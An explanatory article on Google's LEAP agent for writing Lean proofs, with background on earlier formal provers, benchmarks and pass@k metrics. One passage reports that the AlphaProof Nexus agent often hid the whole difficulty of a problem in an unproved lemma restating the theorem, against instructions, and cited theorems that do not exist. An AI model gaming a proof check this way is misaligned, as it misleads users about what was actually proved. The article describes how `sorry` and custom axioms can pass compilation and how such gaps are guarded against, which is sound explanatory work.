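# LEAP, Google's Agent for Proving Theorems in Lean

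## What LEAP is and what a proof in Lean means

LEAP (LLM-in-Lean Environment Agentic Prover) is a system from Google that gets a large language model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. Kung, Song and colleagues described it in *LEAP*, which they posted on the preprint server arXiv on 2 June 2026. Social media accounts and news aggregators then reported that Google DeepMind had raised language models' success rate in mathematics to 70%.

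The 70% is LEAP's score on Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 problems introduced in the same paper as LEAP. A problem counts as solved only when the system produces a formal proof, which is one written in Lean that passes the computer's check. LEAP solved 42 of the 60, with a far better rate on the easier half. The problems resemble those of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students with six problems worth 42 points in all. Writing a proof that a computer can check is harder than writing one in ordinary prose, and language models could already solve many such problems in prose. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a version of its Gemini model, writing in prose, had earned 35 of the 42 points at the 2025 olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

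In the June abstract, Kung and colleagues compare the 70% with under 10% for general-purpose models that write each proof in one go, and 48% for a specialized system of gold-medal standard. By October 2026, Zhou (2026) had reported in *Maestro* that a different system solved 59 of the same 60 problems.

LEAP is the work of both Google Cloud and Google DeepMind. Of the paper's 13 authors, eight are listed under Google Cloud and five under Google DeepMind. The Google Cloud authors include the first author, Po-Nien Kung, and the last, Nanyun Peng, who both also list the University of California, Los Angeles, as an affiliation. The DeepMind authors include Thang Luong, whose earlier benchmark of olympiad problems in prose supplied the 60 problems for the benchmark's Lean version. The paper has three versions, dated 2 June, 3 June and 13 November 2026. The November version adds, among other things,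 a comparison with a coding agent.

With the paper, the team released Lean-IMO-Bench and LEAP's Lean solutions to that benchmark and to the 2025 Putnam competition. The Putnam is an annual contest for undergraduates in North America, and the median score in 2025 was 2 points out of 120. Anyone with a computer can confirm that the published proofs are correct. Kung and colleagues do not mention releasing the agent's code, which prompts the model, runs Lean and keeps track of unfinished work. An outsider would therefore have to rebuild the system from its description to confirm how often LEAP finds such proofs and at what cost.

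### A theorem in Lean

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, which means that its users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code and the computer checks them. Here is a complete Lean file with one small theorem:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem take_away_and_put_back (a b : ℕ) (h : b ≤ a) : a - b + b = a := by
  exact Nat.sub_add_cancel h
```

The line that begins with `theorem` is the statement. It names the theorem, introduces two natural numbers `a` and `b` (0, 1, 2 and so on), and adds an assumption, labelled `h`, that `b` is no larger than `a`. The claim, which follows the next colon, is that subtracting `b` from `a` and then adding `b` gives `a`. Everything after `:=` is the proof, a single instruction that applies `Nat.sub_add_cancel`, a lemma already in Lean's standard library, to the assumption `h`.

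When someone runs the file, Lean's compiler first expands the short proof into one with every logical step written out. Then the kernel, a small core program inside Lean, checks each step against a fixed set of rules. The code that expands proofs is large and may contain bugs, and the proof may come from a language model that is often wrong. But a sound kernel will not accept a proof of a false theorem, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the proof's source.

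Suppose the writer leaves out the assumption `(h : b ≤ a)`. The compiler stops at the last line with an error, because `h` no longer refers to anything. No other proof would work, because the statement is now false. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, and Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so subtracting 5 from 3 and adding it back gives 5. The mistake is easy to miss in prose, where subtracting `b` and adding it back seems to change nothing. Lean's error messages show which line failed and often what remained to prove there, and systems such as LEAP return them to the language model for another try.

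A writer who does not yet have a proof can put the word `sorry` in its place. Lean then accepts the file with a warning and treats the theorem as proved. Mathematicians use `sorry` to lay out a long argument before filling in the parts. Each problem in Lean-IMO-Bench is given as a statement followed by `sorry`, which the prover has to replace with a proof. LEAP also writes `sorry` under lemmas it has proposed but not yet proved.

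A Lean file can compile without containing a finished proof. LeanFrontier, an open library of machine-generated Lean mathematics, rejects any contribution that contains `sorry` or custom axioms, which are statements the writer declares true without proof. If custom axioms were allowed, a file could pass by declaring the desired theorem as an axiom and then citing that axiom as the proof, and the kernel would find no faulty step.

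The first line of the example loads mathlib, the community's library of definitions and theorems already proved in Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says it has more than two million lines and covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of what graduate students learn. Without it, a proof about polynomials would have to begin by defining polynomials. Its size is also a difficulty for a prover, which must find the right lemma among a great many, cite it by its exact name and supply every assumption in the form the lemma requires. To help with this, LEAP uses LeanSearch, a search engine for mathlib.

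The kernel cannot check whether a statement expresses what its author meant. If a theorem's assumptions contradict one another by mistake, for example, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept a correct proof of a worthless theorem. Somebody therefore has to read the statement, which is why Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, tell mathematicians to learn to read Lean even if a language model writes it for them. Lean experts wrote and checked all 60 statements in Lean-IMO-Bench by hand.

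### Why a convincing prose proof can fail to compile

Prose proofs leave a lot for the reader to fill in and are slow to check. Kung and colleagues give the example of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, where referees spent four years on Thomas Hales's proof and could say only that they were "99% certain" of it. A formal verification that took about a decade settled the matter. Vals AI built *ProofBench*, another benchmark of Lean proofs, with the same concern in mind. A language model's fluent prose solution can hide a logical error or an unstated assumption that takes a human a long time to find.

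But a correct prose proof can fail in Lean too. The first problem in Lean-IMO-Bench, also the first problem of the 2019 IMO, concerns functions f from the integers to the integers such that f(2x) + 2f(y) = f(f(x + y)) for all x and y. In LEAP's prose proof, c stands for f(0). Setting x = 0 gives f(f(y)) = 2f(y) + c, and using this on the right-hand side of the original equation gives f(2x) + 2f(y) = 2f(x + y) + c. Setting y = 0 in that gives f(2x) = 2f(x) − c. Combining the last two equations and halving yields f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − c. If g(x) = f(x) − c, then g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y), and by "standard induction" g(x) = kx for some fixed integer k. Substituting f(x) = kx + c into the original equation and matching coefficients shows that either f is zero everywhere or f(x) = 2x + c.

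Lean has no "standard induction" step, though a mathematician would accept the phrase without further explanation. Ordinary induction covers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but x here can also be negative, so LEAP's Lean proof does the induction and then treats the negative integers as a separate case. Lean has no "matching coefficients" step either. The proof substitutes particular numbers for x and y, derives k(k − 2) = 0, cites a lemma that a product is zero only if one of its factors is, and then handles k = 0 and k = 2 separately. It must also show that the functions found satisfy the equation.

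The Lean version is easier than the original in one respect. Its statement already names all such functions, so only the proof remains, whereas olympiad contestants also had to find them.

Longer proofs leave more room for small errors. *From Sorry to QED* (Feng, 2026) describes how a single missing side condition or misapplied lemma makes Lean reject a script whose outline is otherwise viable. A human grader might forgive or miss such a slip, but Lean's kernel accepts only a complete proof. As a rough illustration, if a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will get a 100-step proof entirely right about 13% of the time.

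Kung and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty lies in this translation. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Google model that LEAP uses, a correct prose proof of each benchmark problem and asked it to write the proof in Lean, with 128 tries per problem. It succeeded at least once on 20.0% of the 30 easier problems and 3.3% of the 30 harder ones, the same rates as when it had to find the proofs itself. The team concludes that the bottleneck is writing valid Lean, not mathematical reasoning. Writing Lean does seem to be a bottleneck, since supplying the proofs raised neither rate. The evidence that mathematical reasoning isn't also a bottleneck is weaker for the harder problems. To show that models can already solve the problems in prose, the team relies on results from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which human graders gave 55.2% on the easier set but only 17.6% on the harder one.

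### Models, agents and the counting of attempts

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a general-purpose model, not specially trained to write Lean. A specialized prover has such training, usually on a large set of formal proofs. One example is Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which Kung and colleagues use for comparison. LEAP is an agent framework, a program that repeatedly calls a model, runs tools such as the Lean compiler on its output, and stores the results. LEAP and Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the 70% together, and the model does far worse on its own.

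How much worse depends on the measure of success. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves in at least one of k independent attempts. This can be much higher than the average success rate per attempt. For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of five problems. It solves one problem five times, another once, and the other three never. Its pass@10 is 40%, because it solved two of the five problems, but its average success rate is 12%, because six of the 50 attempts worked.

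If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, that chance is about 40% with ten attempts and over 99% with 128. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. A high pass@k with a low average success rate therefore suggests that a model can solve certain problems, but unreliably.

Pass@k is a more useful measure for Lean proofs than for prose ones. If a model writes 128 prose solutions and one is right, somebody still has to find it, whereas Lean's kernel can pick out the valid proof among 128 attempts with very little computation.

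Gemini 3.1 Pro's own results on Lean-IMO-Bench, without a prose proof to work from, show the gap:

| Problems | Solved at least once in 128 attempts | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Easier 30 | 20.0% | 4.6% |
| Harder 30 | 3.3% | 0.2% |

On the easier set, the model solved six problems, succeeding in a little under a quarter of its attempts at them, and failed all 128 attempts at each of the other 24. On the harder set, it solved one problem, in roughly eight of 128 attempts. Over all 60 problems, it solved 11.7% at least once (pass@128), and 2.4% of its attempts succeeded. The "under 10%" in the headline comparison therefore fits the average per attempt, not pass@128.

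LEAP's 70% is based on yet another unit, the rollout, which is one complete run of an agent on a problem. The agent starts with only the statement and continues until it finishes a proof or exhausts its budget. Kung and colleagues gave LEAP two rollouts per problem and counted a problem as solved if either one succeeded. A single rollout can contain many calls to the model, with compiler errors and revisions in between, so the figure of two can't be compared directly with 128. When the team ran Hilbert, an earlier agent, for comparison, they allowed each rollout up to seven days.

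## Lean provers before June 2026

When LEAP appeared, researchers had been using language models to write formal proofs for about six years. In the earliest systems, the computer checked each step as the model proposed it. Later models wrote whole proofs before any check, and after that many of the strongest systems worked lemma by lemma. Until January 2026, nearly all the leading provers relied on a model specially trained in formal proofs. That month a coding agent without such a model matched the best of them.

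### Single steps, whole proofs and sketches

A Lean proof is usually a series of tactics, instructions such as "split this into two cases" or "simplify this expression". After each tactic, Lean shows the proof state, which lists the available assumptions and the goals left to prove. In early provers, a language model read the proof state and proposed several candidates for the next tactic, the proof assistant tried them, and a search program chose which resulting states to continue from.

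The literature survey in *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) includes GPT-f from 2020 and hypertree proof search from 2022. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports their results on miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. A version of GPT-f that also learned from its own successful proofs solved 36.6%, and hypertree proof search solved 41.0%.

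This kind of search is difficult because there are so many possible paths. If a model proposes ten tactics at every step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps, so the program has to identify promising states early. Whole-proof generation avoids the search by having the model write the entire proof in one go. The proof assistant then accepts or rejects it, so a single mistake makes the whole proof fail. Hubert and colleagues credit a system called Baldur with pioneering this approach.

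"Draft, sketch, and prove", a method from 2022, uses a prose proof as a plan. A person or a language model drafts the proof in prose. A model then turns the draft into a formal sketch, which states the main intermediate claims but leaves their proofs blank, and an automatic prover tries to fill in the blanks. Baldur and "draft, sketch, and prove" both worked with Isabelle, another proof assistant, but the ideas carry over to Lean. A very short sketch in Lean could look like this:

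```lean
import Mathlib

lemma consecutive_product_even (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  sorry

theorem still_even (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) + 2 := by
  exact dvd_add (consecutive_product_even n) (dvd_refl 2)
```

The symbol `∣` means "divides". The theorem is that n(n + 1) + 2 is always even, and its proof adds two even numbers, n(n + 1) and 2. Lean can check this argument before anyone has proved the lemma that n(n + 1) is even. A prover can then work on the lemma alone, and if it fails, the rest of the proof is not lost.

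### Models trained to write Lean

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, took step-by-step search much further. It combines a search program with a neural network of 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Given a proof state, the network proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. Hubert and colleagues trained the network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples from mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a human used there.

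AlphaProof's central training stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. This requires many problems, and people had written far too few in Lean, so the team adapted a Gemini model to translate problems from prose. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, so even a mistranslated one gave it practice.

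The reward was −1 for each tactic, so shorter proofs scored higher. When a tactic split a goal into several subgoals, only the longest branch counted. For example, splitting a theorem into branches of 3 and 12 steps would score −12, while splitting it into branches of 7 and 8 steps would score −8. Training therefore favored the more even split, even though both take 15 steps in total. Proving a goal takes only one successful tactic, and a tactic succeeds only if all its subgoals have proofs. This search structure is called an AND-OR tree, and LEAP uses a related structure for lemmas.

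For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the test. It generated variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and practiced on them. The table gives its scores for increasing amounts of time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The olympiad problems exclude geometry, which mathlib did not support well enough.

| Average computing time per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
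|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024 that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. They scored 28 of 42 points, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including one that only five contestants solved, and took two to three days on each. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Experts wrote the problem statements in Lean, and where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini model supplied hundreds of guesses. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

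The main training run used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

Other developers trained large language models to write longer stretches of Lean. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning to break theorems into subgoals. The model's output mixes explanations in ordinary language with Lean code. It solved 88.9% of the high-school problems in miniF2F, but the proofs DeepSeek published cover only 5.3% of the undergraduate Putnam problems in the table above. AlphaProof solved 27.9% of those Putnam problems in two TPU-minutes each.

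ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built its prover around lemmas. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a model that writes lemmas as separate statements, as in the sketch above, rather than inside one long proof. The system can track which lemmas it has proved, work on each independently, and combine lemmas from different attempts at the same problem. It then revises its proof until Lean accepts it. According to *Aristotle* (2025), which describes a rival system, Seed-Prover reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad problems with proofs written in Lean.

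Goedel-Prover-V2, from August 2025, is a specialized prover that anyone can download and build into larger systems. Its developers trained it on synthetic problems and taught it to correct its own proofs. It has versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters.

### General models working with specialized provers

By 2025, general-purpose models were good at planning proofs in prose, while specialized provers were better at writing short pieces of Lean. Hilbert, an agent framework published in September 2025, combines the two kinds of model. A general-purpose model works out an argument in prose and divides the theorem into subgoals, and a specialized prover tries to prove each one. If a subgoal is too hard, Hilbert divides it into smaller ones, repeatedly if necessary. When Kung and colleagues ran Hilbert with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, it solved four of the 12 problems from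 the 2025 Putnam. Neither model alone solved any of them in 128 attempts.

Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, also uses prose reasoning to guide a specialized prover, but its prover builds the proof one step at a time. It too reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad problems. According to the *Aristotle* paper, there was no clear winner between step-by-step and whole-proof systems, which had taken turns at the top of the benchmarks over the previous two years.

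The December 2025 Putnam soon became a common test for such systems. In a comparison in *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Aristotle solved ten of the 12 problems. Step-by-step provers tend to write very short proofs, and Aristotle's proof of problem A1 took 45 lines, while those of three other systems took between 365 and 631.

ByteDance's next prover, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 11 of the 12. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a model trained to act as an agent. The model first reasons in ordinary language, then searches for relevant theorems and submits lemmas to Lean one at a time. The system stores each lemma that compiles so the model can reuse it without writing it out again, which saves space in the context window, the limited text a model can take into account at once. Kung and colleagues group Seed-Prover 1.5 with Hilbert and Aristotle as systems that reason in prose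 with a general model and write Lean with a specialized one. The division is less clear in Seed-Prover 1.5, because the same model reasons in ordinary language, calls the tools, and writes the Lean.

### Coding agents

Seed-Prover 1.5 needed large-scale training to learn to use Lean's tools. General-purpose coding agents could already run programs, read error messages and revise their code, and a Lean proof is code. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues published Numina-Lean-Agent, which connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a set of mathematical tools. Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model, directed the system.

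One group of tools lets the agent inspect the current proof state, run pieces of Lean code and try several tactics at the same point. Another tool, LeanDex, searches for theorems by meaning. With a third, the agent can ask other language models for advice when it is stuck. The most important tool in the team's tests was the "informal prover", which writes a solution in prose before the agent attempts a proof in Lean. One copy of Gemini 3 Pro drafts the solution and another checks it three times. If any check finds a mistake, the first copy revises the draft, for up to 20 rounds.

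Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, with internet search turned off. The team also tested it with parts removed:

| Version of Numina-Lean-Agent | Putnam 2025 problems solved |
|---|---|
| Without the informal prover | 4 of 12 |
| With the informal prover | 11 of 12 |
| With the informal prover and a subagent for A5 | 12 of 12 |

On problem B4, the team also compared revising one prose solution with writing a fresh one each time. Revision led to a Lean proof after five rounds, but ten fresh solutions did not.

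Problem A5 is to prove that a certain zigzag kind of permutation is the most numerous. The agent repeatedly got stuck on one central lemma. Liu and colleagues suspected that the record of earlier work had grown too long for the model to stay focused, so they assigned the lemma to a subagent, a separate run of the model given only that part. GPT-5.2 supplied hints in prose. The whole problem took 34 hours and had a budget of about $1,000. The team budgeted about $300 for B6 and $50 for each of the other ten problems, bringing the total to roughly $1,800.

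AxiomProver, from the company Axiom Math, had already solved all 12. It solved A5 in under nine hours, while Numina-Lean-Agent took 34 because it worked strictly in sequence. Liu and colleagues call AxiomProver closed-source and describe it as an autonomous "multi-agent ensemble", in which several agents work on a problem together. This description doesn't specify which models it uses, how they divide the work or whether any of them has special training. Its result therefore shows that an AI system could solve the problems, but it is not evidence for or against specialized provers.

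Coding agents also formalized research mathematics. With a mathematician and a Lean expert, Numina-Lean-Agent turned a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities into more than 8,000 lines of Lean in under two weeks. The humans gave hints and edited a blueprint, a plan that breaks the theorem into lemmas. The agent sometimes found that a statement it had been asked to prove was false, and corrected it.

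Archon, another agent built on general-purpose models, completed a larger task with less help. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired it with Rethlas, an agent that tries to write proofs in prose. They gave Rethlas a question that the mathematician D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014, whether weak quasi-completeness, a property of certain algebraic structures, implies the stronger property of quasi-completeness. Rethlas constructed a counterexample in about 45 minutes. It relied on a theorem from a paper by Jensen with no obvious connection to the question, which it found using a search engine that covers about 13.6 million mathematical statements.

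Archon then turned the argument into about 19,000 lines of Lean in roughly 80 hours of running time. It had to formalize results from six other papers and fill in steps missing from the prose. Humans helped only by downloading paywalled papers. The team used three Claude Code subscriptions at $200 a month each. They estimate that an expert writes 150 to 250 lines of Lean a day. At that rate, the work would take one person several months.

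Archon divides its work between two agents for much the same reason that Numina-Lean-Agent needed a subagent. Ju and colleagues found that in long sessions, a growing record of failed attempts made the model more likely to give up on a difficult lemma. A "plan agent" therefore starts with a fresh context, breaks the project into tasks and gives guidance, while a "Lean agent" writes the proofs. When the Lean agent is stuck, it reports back and the plan agent revises the strategy.

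Archon received a complete prose argument and had to formalize it. In the Putnam test, Numina-Lean-Agent started from the Lean statement of each problem and had to find the argument as well as formalize it.

### AlphaProof Nexus and its basic agent

In May 2026, less than two weeks before LEAP, another Google DeepMind team published the largest test so far of formal provers on open problems. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, introduced AlphaProof Nexus, a framework for building proof-writing agents around Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that LEAP uses. They built four:

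| Agent | What it adds to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean |
|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing |
| Basic with AlphaProof | AlphaProof, to prove or disprove individual subgoals |
| Evolutionary | A shared pool of proof sketches |
| Full-featured | Both AlphaProof and the shared pool |

The basic agent runs one or more independent copies of Gemini. Each copy edits a Lean file, receives Lean's error messages and tries again. If a copy runs out of turns before finishing, it writes a note on its findings and passes the file to a new session.

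The evolutionary agent lets its copies build on one another's work. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so it doesn't show which unfinished sketch is closest to success. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore compares sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The comparisons produce ratings, like those of chess players, that guide which sketches the agent develops further.

The team ran the full-featured agent on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, or variants of them, which volunteers and researchers had already stated in Lean, and it solved nine. Two of the nine were parts of a 1970 question about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. The agent proved that such a set can be fairly dense by building one from widely spaced blocks of numbers.

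Another of the nine, problem 125, shows why a person still has to read the statement. It concerns the sums of two numbers, one written with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and the other with only 0s and 1s in base 4. The original question was whether these sums have positive "density", and the agent found a proof under one reading of that word. The statement was then changed to the more precise "lower density", and the agent solved the corrected version too.

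Solving a problem cost a few hundred dollars on average, but Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that this excludes the considerable cost of the 344 problems the agent failed to solve. In a sample of those failures, the agent had often hidden the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, despite instructions not to. In other cases it relied on supposedly known theorems that did not exist.

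The agent also tried 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of number sequences and their properties, and proved 44 of them. Gemini had translated all 492 into Lean, so the agent first had to show that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence. The team then checked by hand that the 44 proved statements matched the original conjectures and had not been proved before. Mathematicians may not have tried hard to prove some of these conjectures. *OEIS Open* (2026), a later benchmark drawn from the same source, cautions that most of its own conjectures have probably received little attention.

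Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the full-featured agent for the large run because simple agents were doing poorly on competition problems at the time. They later tried all four agents on the nine Erdős problems that the full-featured agent had solved. The basic agent solved all nine, given 100 attempts at each.

On problems 125 and 138, the full-featured agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic one, but on the other problems it cost about twice as much. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent made little difference on four of the six problems for which the team plotted detailed results, and saved money on the other two. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models in place of Gemini 3.1 Pro solved any of the nine problems.

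These results suggest that most of the ability came from a strong general-purpose model with access to Lean's feedback. But the test covered only problems that the full-featured agent had solved, so it doesn't show how many of the 353 the basic agent would have solved by itself, or whether the basic agent can solve any that the full-featured one cannot.

### The belief that formal proving needs special training

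Kung and colleagues present LEAP as a challenge to the assumption, behind AlphaProof, Seed-Prover and similar systems, that general-purpose models are ineffective at formal proving without special training. They cite two benchmarks from March 2026, FormalProofBench and TaoBench, as evidence that general-purpose models often do worse than specialized ones, but neither benchmark gives that assumption much support.

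*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 200 problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level. The models could search mathlib and run Lean code, and had up to 40 turns per problem. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 33.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 18.5%. Models that ran code more often tended to score somewhat higher, and a common failure was repeatedly searching for a lemma that did not exist. The scores show that graduate-level Lean was hard for general-purpose models of late 2025, even with tools. The results include no specialized prover, so they can't show whether specialized provers were better.

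*TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does compare the two kinds of model. It uses 150 exercises from the Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many concepts from scratch, including the natural numbers, instead of using mathlib's definitions. The team rewrote each exercise with mathlib's definitions, so that each problem had two mathematically equivalent forms, and gave the models the definitions they needed for Tao's version. Nanyun Peng, the last author of the LEAP paper, is also a senior author of *TAOBENCH*.

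| Model | Kind | Attempts per problem | Solved with mathlib's definitions | Solved with Tao's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | Specialized | 128 | 72.7% | 49.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Specialized | 128 | 70.7% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Specialized | 128 | 69.3% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General-purpose | 8 | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | General-purpose | 8 | 64.7% | 52.0% |
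| Gemini 3 Pro | General-purpose | 8 | 60.7% | 46.0% |

With mathlib's definitions, the best specialized prover solved 109 problems and the best general-purpose model solved 105, but the specialized provers had 16 times as many attempts. With equal attempts, the general-purpose models might well have led. The specialized provers are much smaller, though, and each of their attempts costs less, so at equal cost the comparison could favor either side.

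With Tao's definitions, GPT-5.1 outperformed every specialized prover with only eight attempts. The specialized provers' average fell by about 26 percentage points, and the losses grew with the number of unfamiliar definitions. They solved about 67% of the exercises that required no unfamiliar definitions, but only about 6% of those that required ten or more. Taylor and colleagues conclude that training on mathlib does not carry over reliably to new definitions. This matters for research because mathematicians often have to define new objects before proving anything about them.

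In both benchmarks, the general-purpose models worked without the planning and division of labor that later agents provide. Before LEAP, the strongest evidence against the assumption came from such agents. Numina-Lean-Agent, which used only general-purpose language models, solved one more Putnam problem than Seed-Prover 1.5 and two more than Aristotle. Archon formalized a new research result, also without a specialized prover. LEAP was not the first system to do well in Lean with general-purpose models alone.

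The samples of twelve Putnam problems and nine Erdős problems are both small. Numina-Lean-Agent's developers set a larger budget for the two hardest Putnam problems, and the full-featured agent, which includes AlphaProof, was still clearly cheaper on two of the Erdős problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues expect that cost advantage to shrink as general-purpose models improve, and they see a shift under way from specialized systems to simple agents.

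## How LEAP builds a proof

Like the basic agent in AlphaProof Nexus, LEAP gives its model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a theorem stated in Lean and a compiler that reports errors. When a proof is too long for the model to get right in one file, the basic agent keeps editing the file, while LEAP divides the theorem into lemmas and records them in a graph. LEAP then applies the same procedure to each lemma until it reaches ones the model can prove directly.

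### The Lean Blueprint tool

Kung and colleagues modeled LEAP on how mathematicians organize large formalization projects. Many of these projects use Lean Blueprint, a tool hosted on Patrick Massot's GitHub page. The tool dates from 2020, according to its documentation on PyPI (*Lean blueprints*), and was first used to formalize sphere eversion, the theorem that a sphere allowed to pass through itself can be turned inside out without a crease.

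A blueprint is a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, with tags that connect it to Lean. One tag gives the name of the matching statement in Lean. Another lists the earlier results that a statement or proof relies on, and a third marks the Lean version as finished. The software uses the tags to draw a graph that links each result to the ones it depends on. Orange marks statements that still need work in prose, blue marks those ready for someone to write in Lean, and shades of green mark finished ones.

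People can then divide the work. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote on Mastodon that a contributor can prove one lemma without fully understanding the overall proof, while someone who does understand it can improve the blueprint without knowing how Lean works. LEAP relies on the same separation, so a model call to prove one small lemma doesn't need the project's whole history in its context window.

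Kung and colleagues' main example is the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard leads the project, which has funding until September 2029, according to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. The blueprint for its first phase is 86 pages long.

In September 2026, three months after LEAP appeared, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that agents running its model Claude had written a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maintains a graph of theorem statements from which agents choose what to prove next. Their success is good evidence for keeping a proof plan in a graph outside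 the model, on a far larger scale than LEAP's. It doesn't isolate the graph's effect, though, because Prove2Me also sped up compilation and let agents search for existing theorems by description.

A blueprint also explains a proof to human readers. In *FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Buzzard wrote that the Imperial project would continue, partly because it had promised a document that lets people explore the modern proof. Claude had formalized an older proof. LEAP keeps a prose plan beside each piece of Lean, and Kung and colleagues argue that this lets a person see why the agent chose a step. But LEAP's graph is mainly a working record for the agent. LEAP marks a goal as proved only after Lean has compiled the proof, which is stricter than Lean Blueprint, where a person can tag a result as proved without that check.

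### The procedure step by step

LEAP starts by storing the theorem as its first goal, and then calls a procedure that works roughly like this:

```text
prove(goal):
    if the graph marks goal as proved: return true
    context = statement of goal, its dependencies, related lemmas

    # First, try a direct proof
    prose = model writes an ordinary proof of goal, given context
    code  = model translates prose into Lean, with help from LeanSearch
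    for up to R versions of code:
        if code compiles without sorry:
            mark goal as proved
            return true
        code = model revises code, given Lean's error messages

    # If that fails, divide the goal into lemmas
    for up to B blueprints:
        blueprint = model proposes lemmas and explains how they give goal
        sketch    = model translates blueprint into Lean
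        revise sketch until it compiles with sorry only in the new lemmas
        if it never compiles: try the next blueprint
        if the reviewer rejects it: try the next blueprint
        if it would create a cycle in the graph: try the next blueprint
        store sketch and its lemmas in the graph
        if prove(lemma) returns true for every lemma that sketch uses:
            mark goal as proved
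            return true

    return false
```

R and B are limits that anyone rebuilding the system would have to choose. When Kung and colleagues tested the direct stage alone, they allowed one initial attempt and up to 20 revisions.

A component called the state reader looks up the goal's statement, its dependencies, and lemmas elsewhere in the graph that may be relevant. The model then writes a proof in prose before it writes any Lean. Gemini is much better at prose proofs than at Lean proofs, and a prose plan lets it work out the argument before dealing with Lean's syntax and the exact names of lemmas.

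LeanSearch helps users find mathlib theorems whose names they don't know. Somebody working on the functional equation in the benchmark's first problem knows that a product is zero only if one of its factors is, but may not know that mathlib calls this fact `mul_eq_zero`. The search page in mathlib's documentation searches by formal name. *A Semantic Search Engine for Mathlib4* (2024) describes how LeanSearch's developers translated mathlib's formal statements into ordinary language and stored each translation with its original. LeanSearch expands a user's plain-language query to make the context clearer, then returns the theorems closest in meaning.

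If the direct attempt fails, LEAP asks the model for a blueprint with supporting lemmas, and the model then turns the blueprint into a proof sketch. LEAP allows `sorry` only as the proof of a newly proposed lemma. Without that rule, the model could leave a gap in the main proof that the graph didn't list as a goal, and LEAP might then prove every lemma without proving the theorem.

A second call to a language model reviews the proposed lemmas, and the example from Putnam problem A5 below shows why. The state writer, which updates the graph, makes the last check. It rejects any sketch that would make a goal depend on itself, directly or through other lemmas. Suppose one sketch proves lemma A from lemma B, and another proves B from A. Each compiles because Lean accepts the `sorry` lemma in it without proof, but together they prove neither lemma. They also couldn't go into one finished Lean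 file, where a theorem can cite only earlier results.

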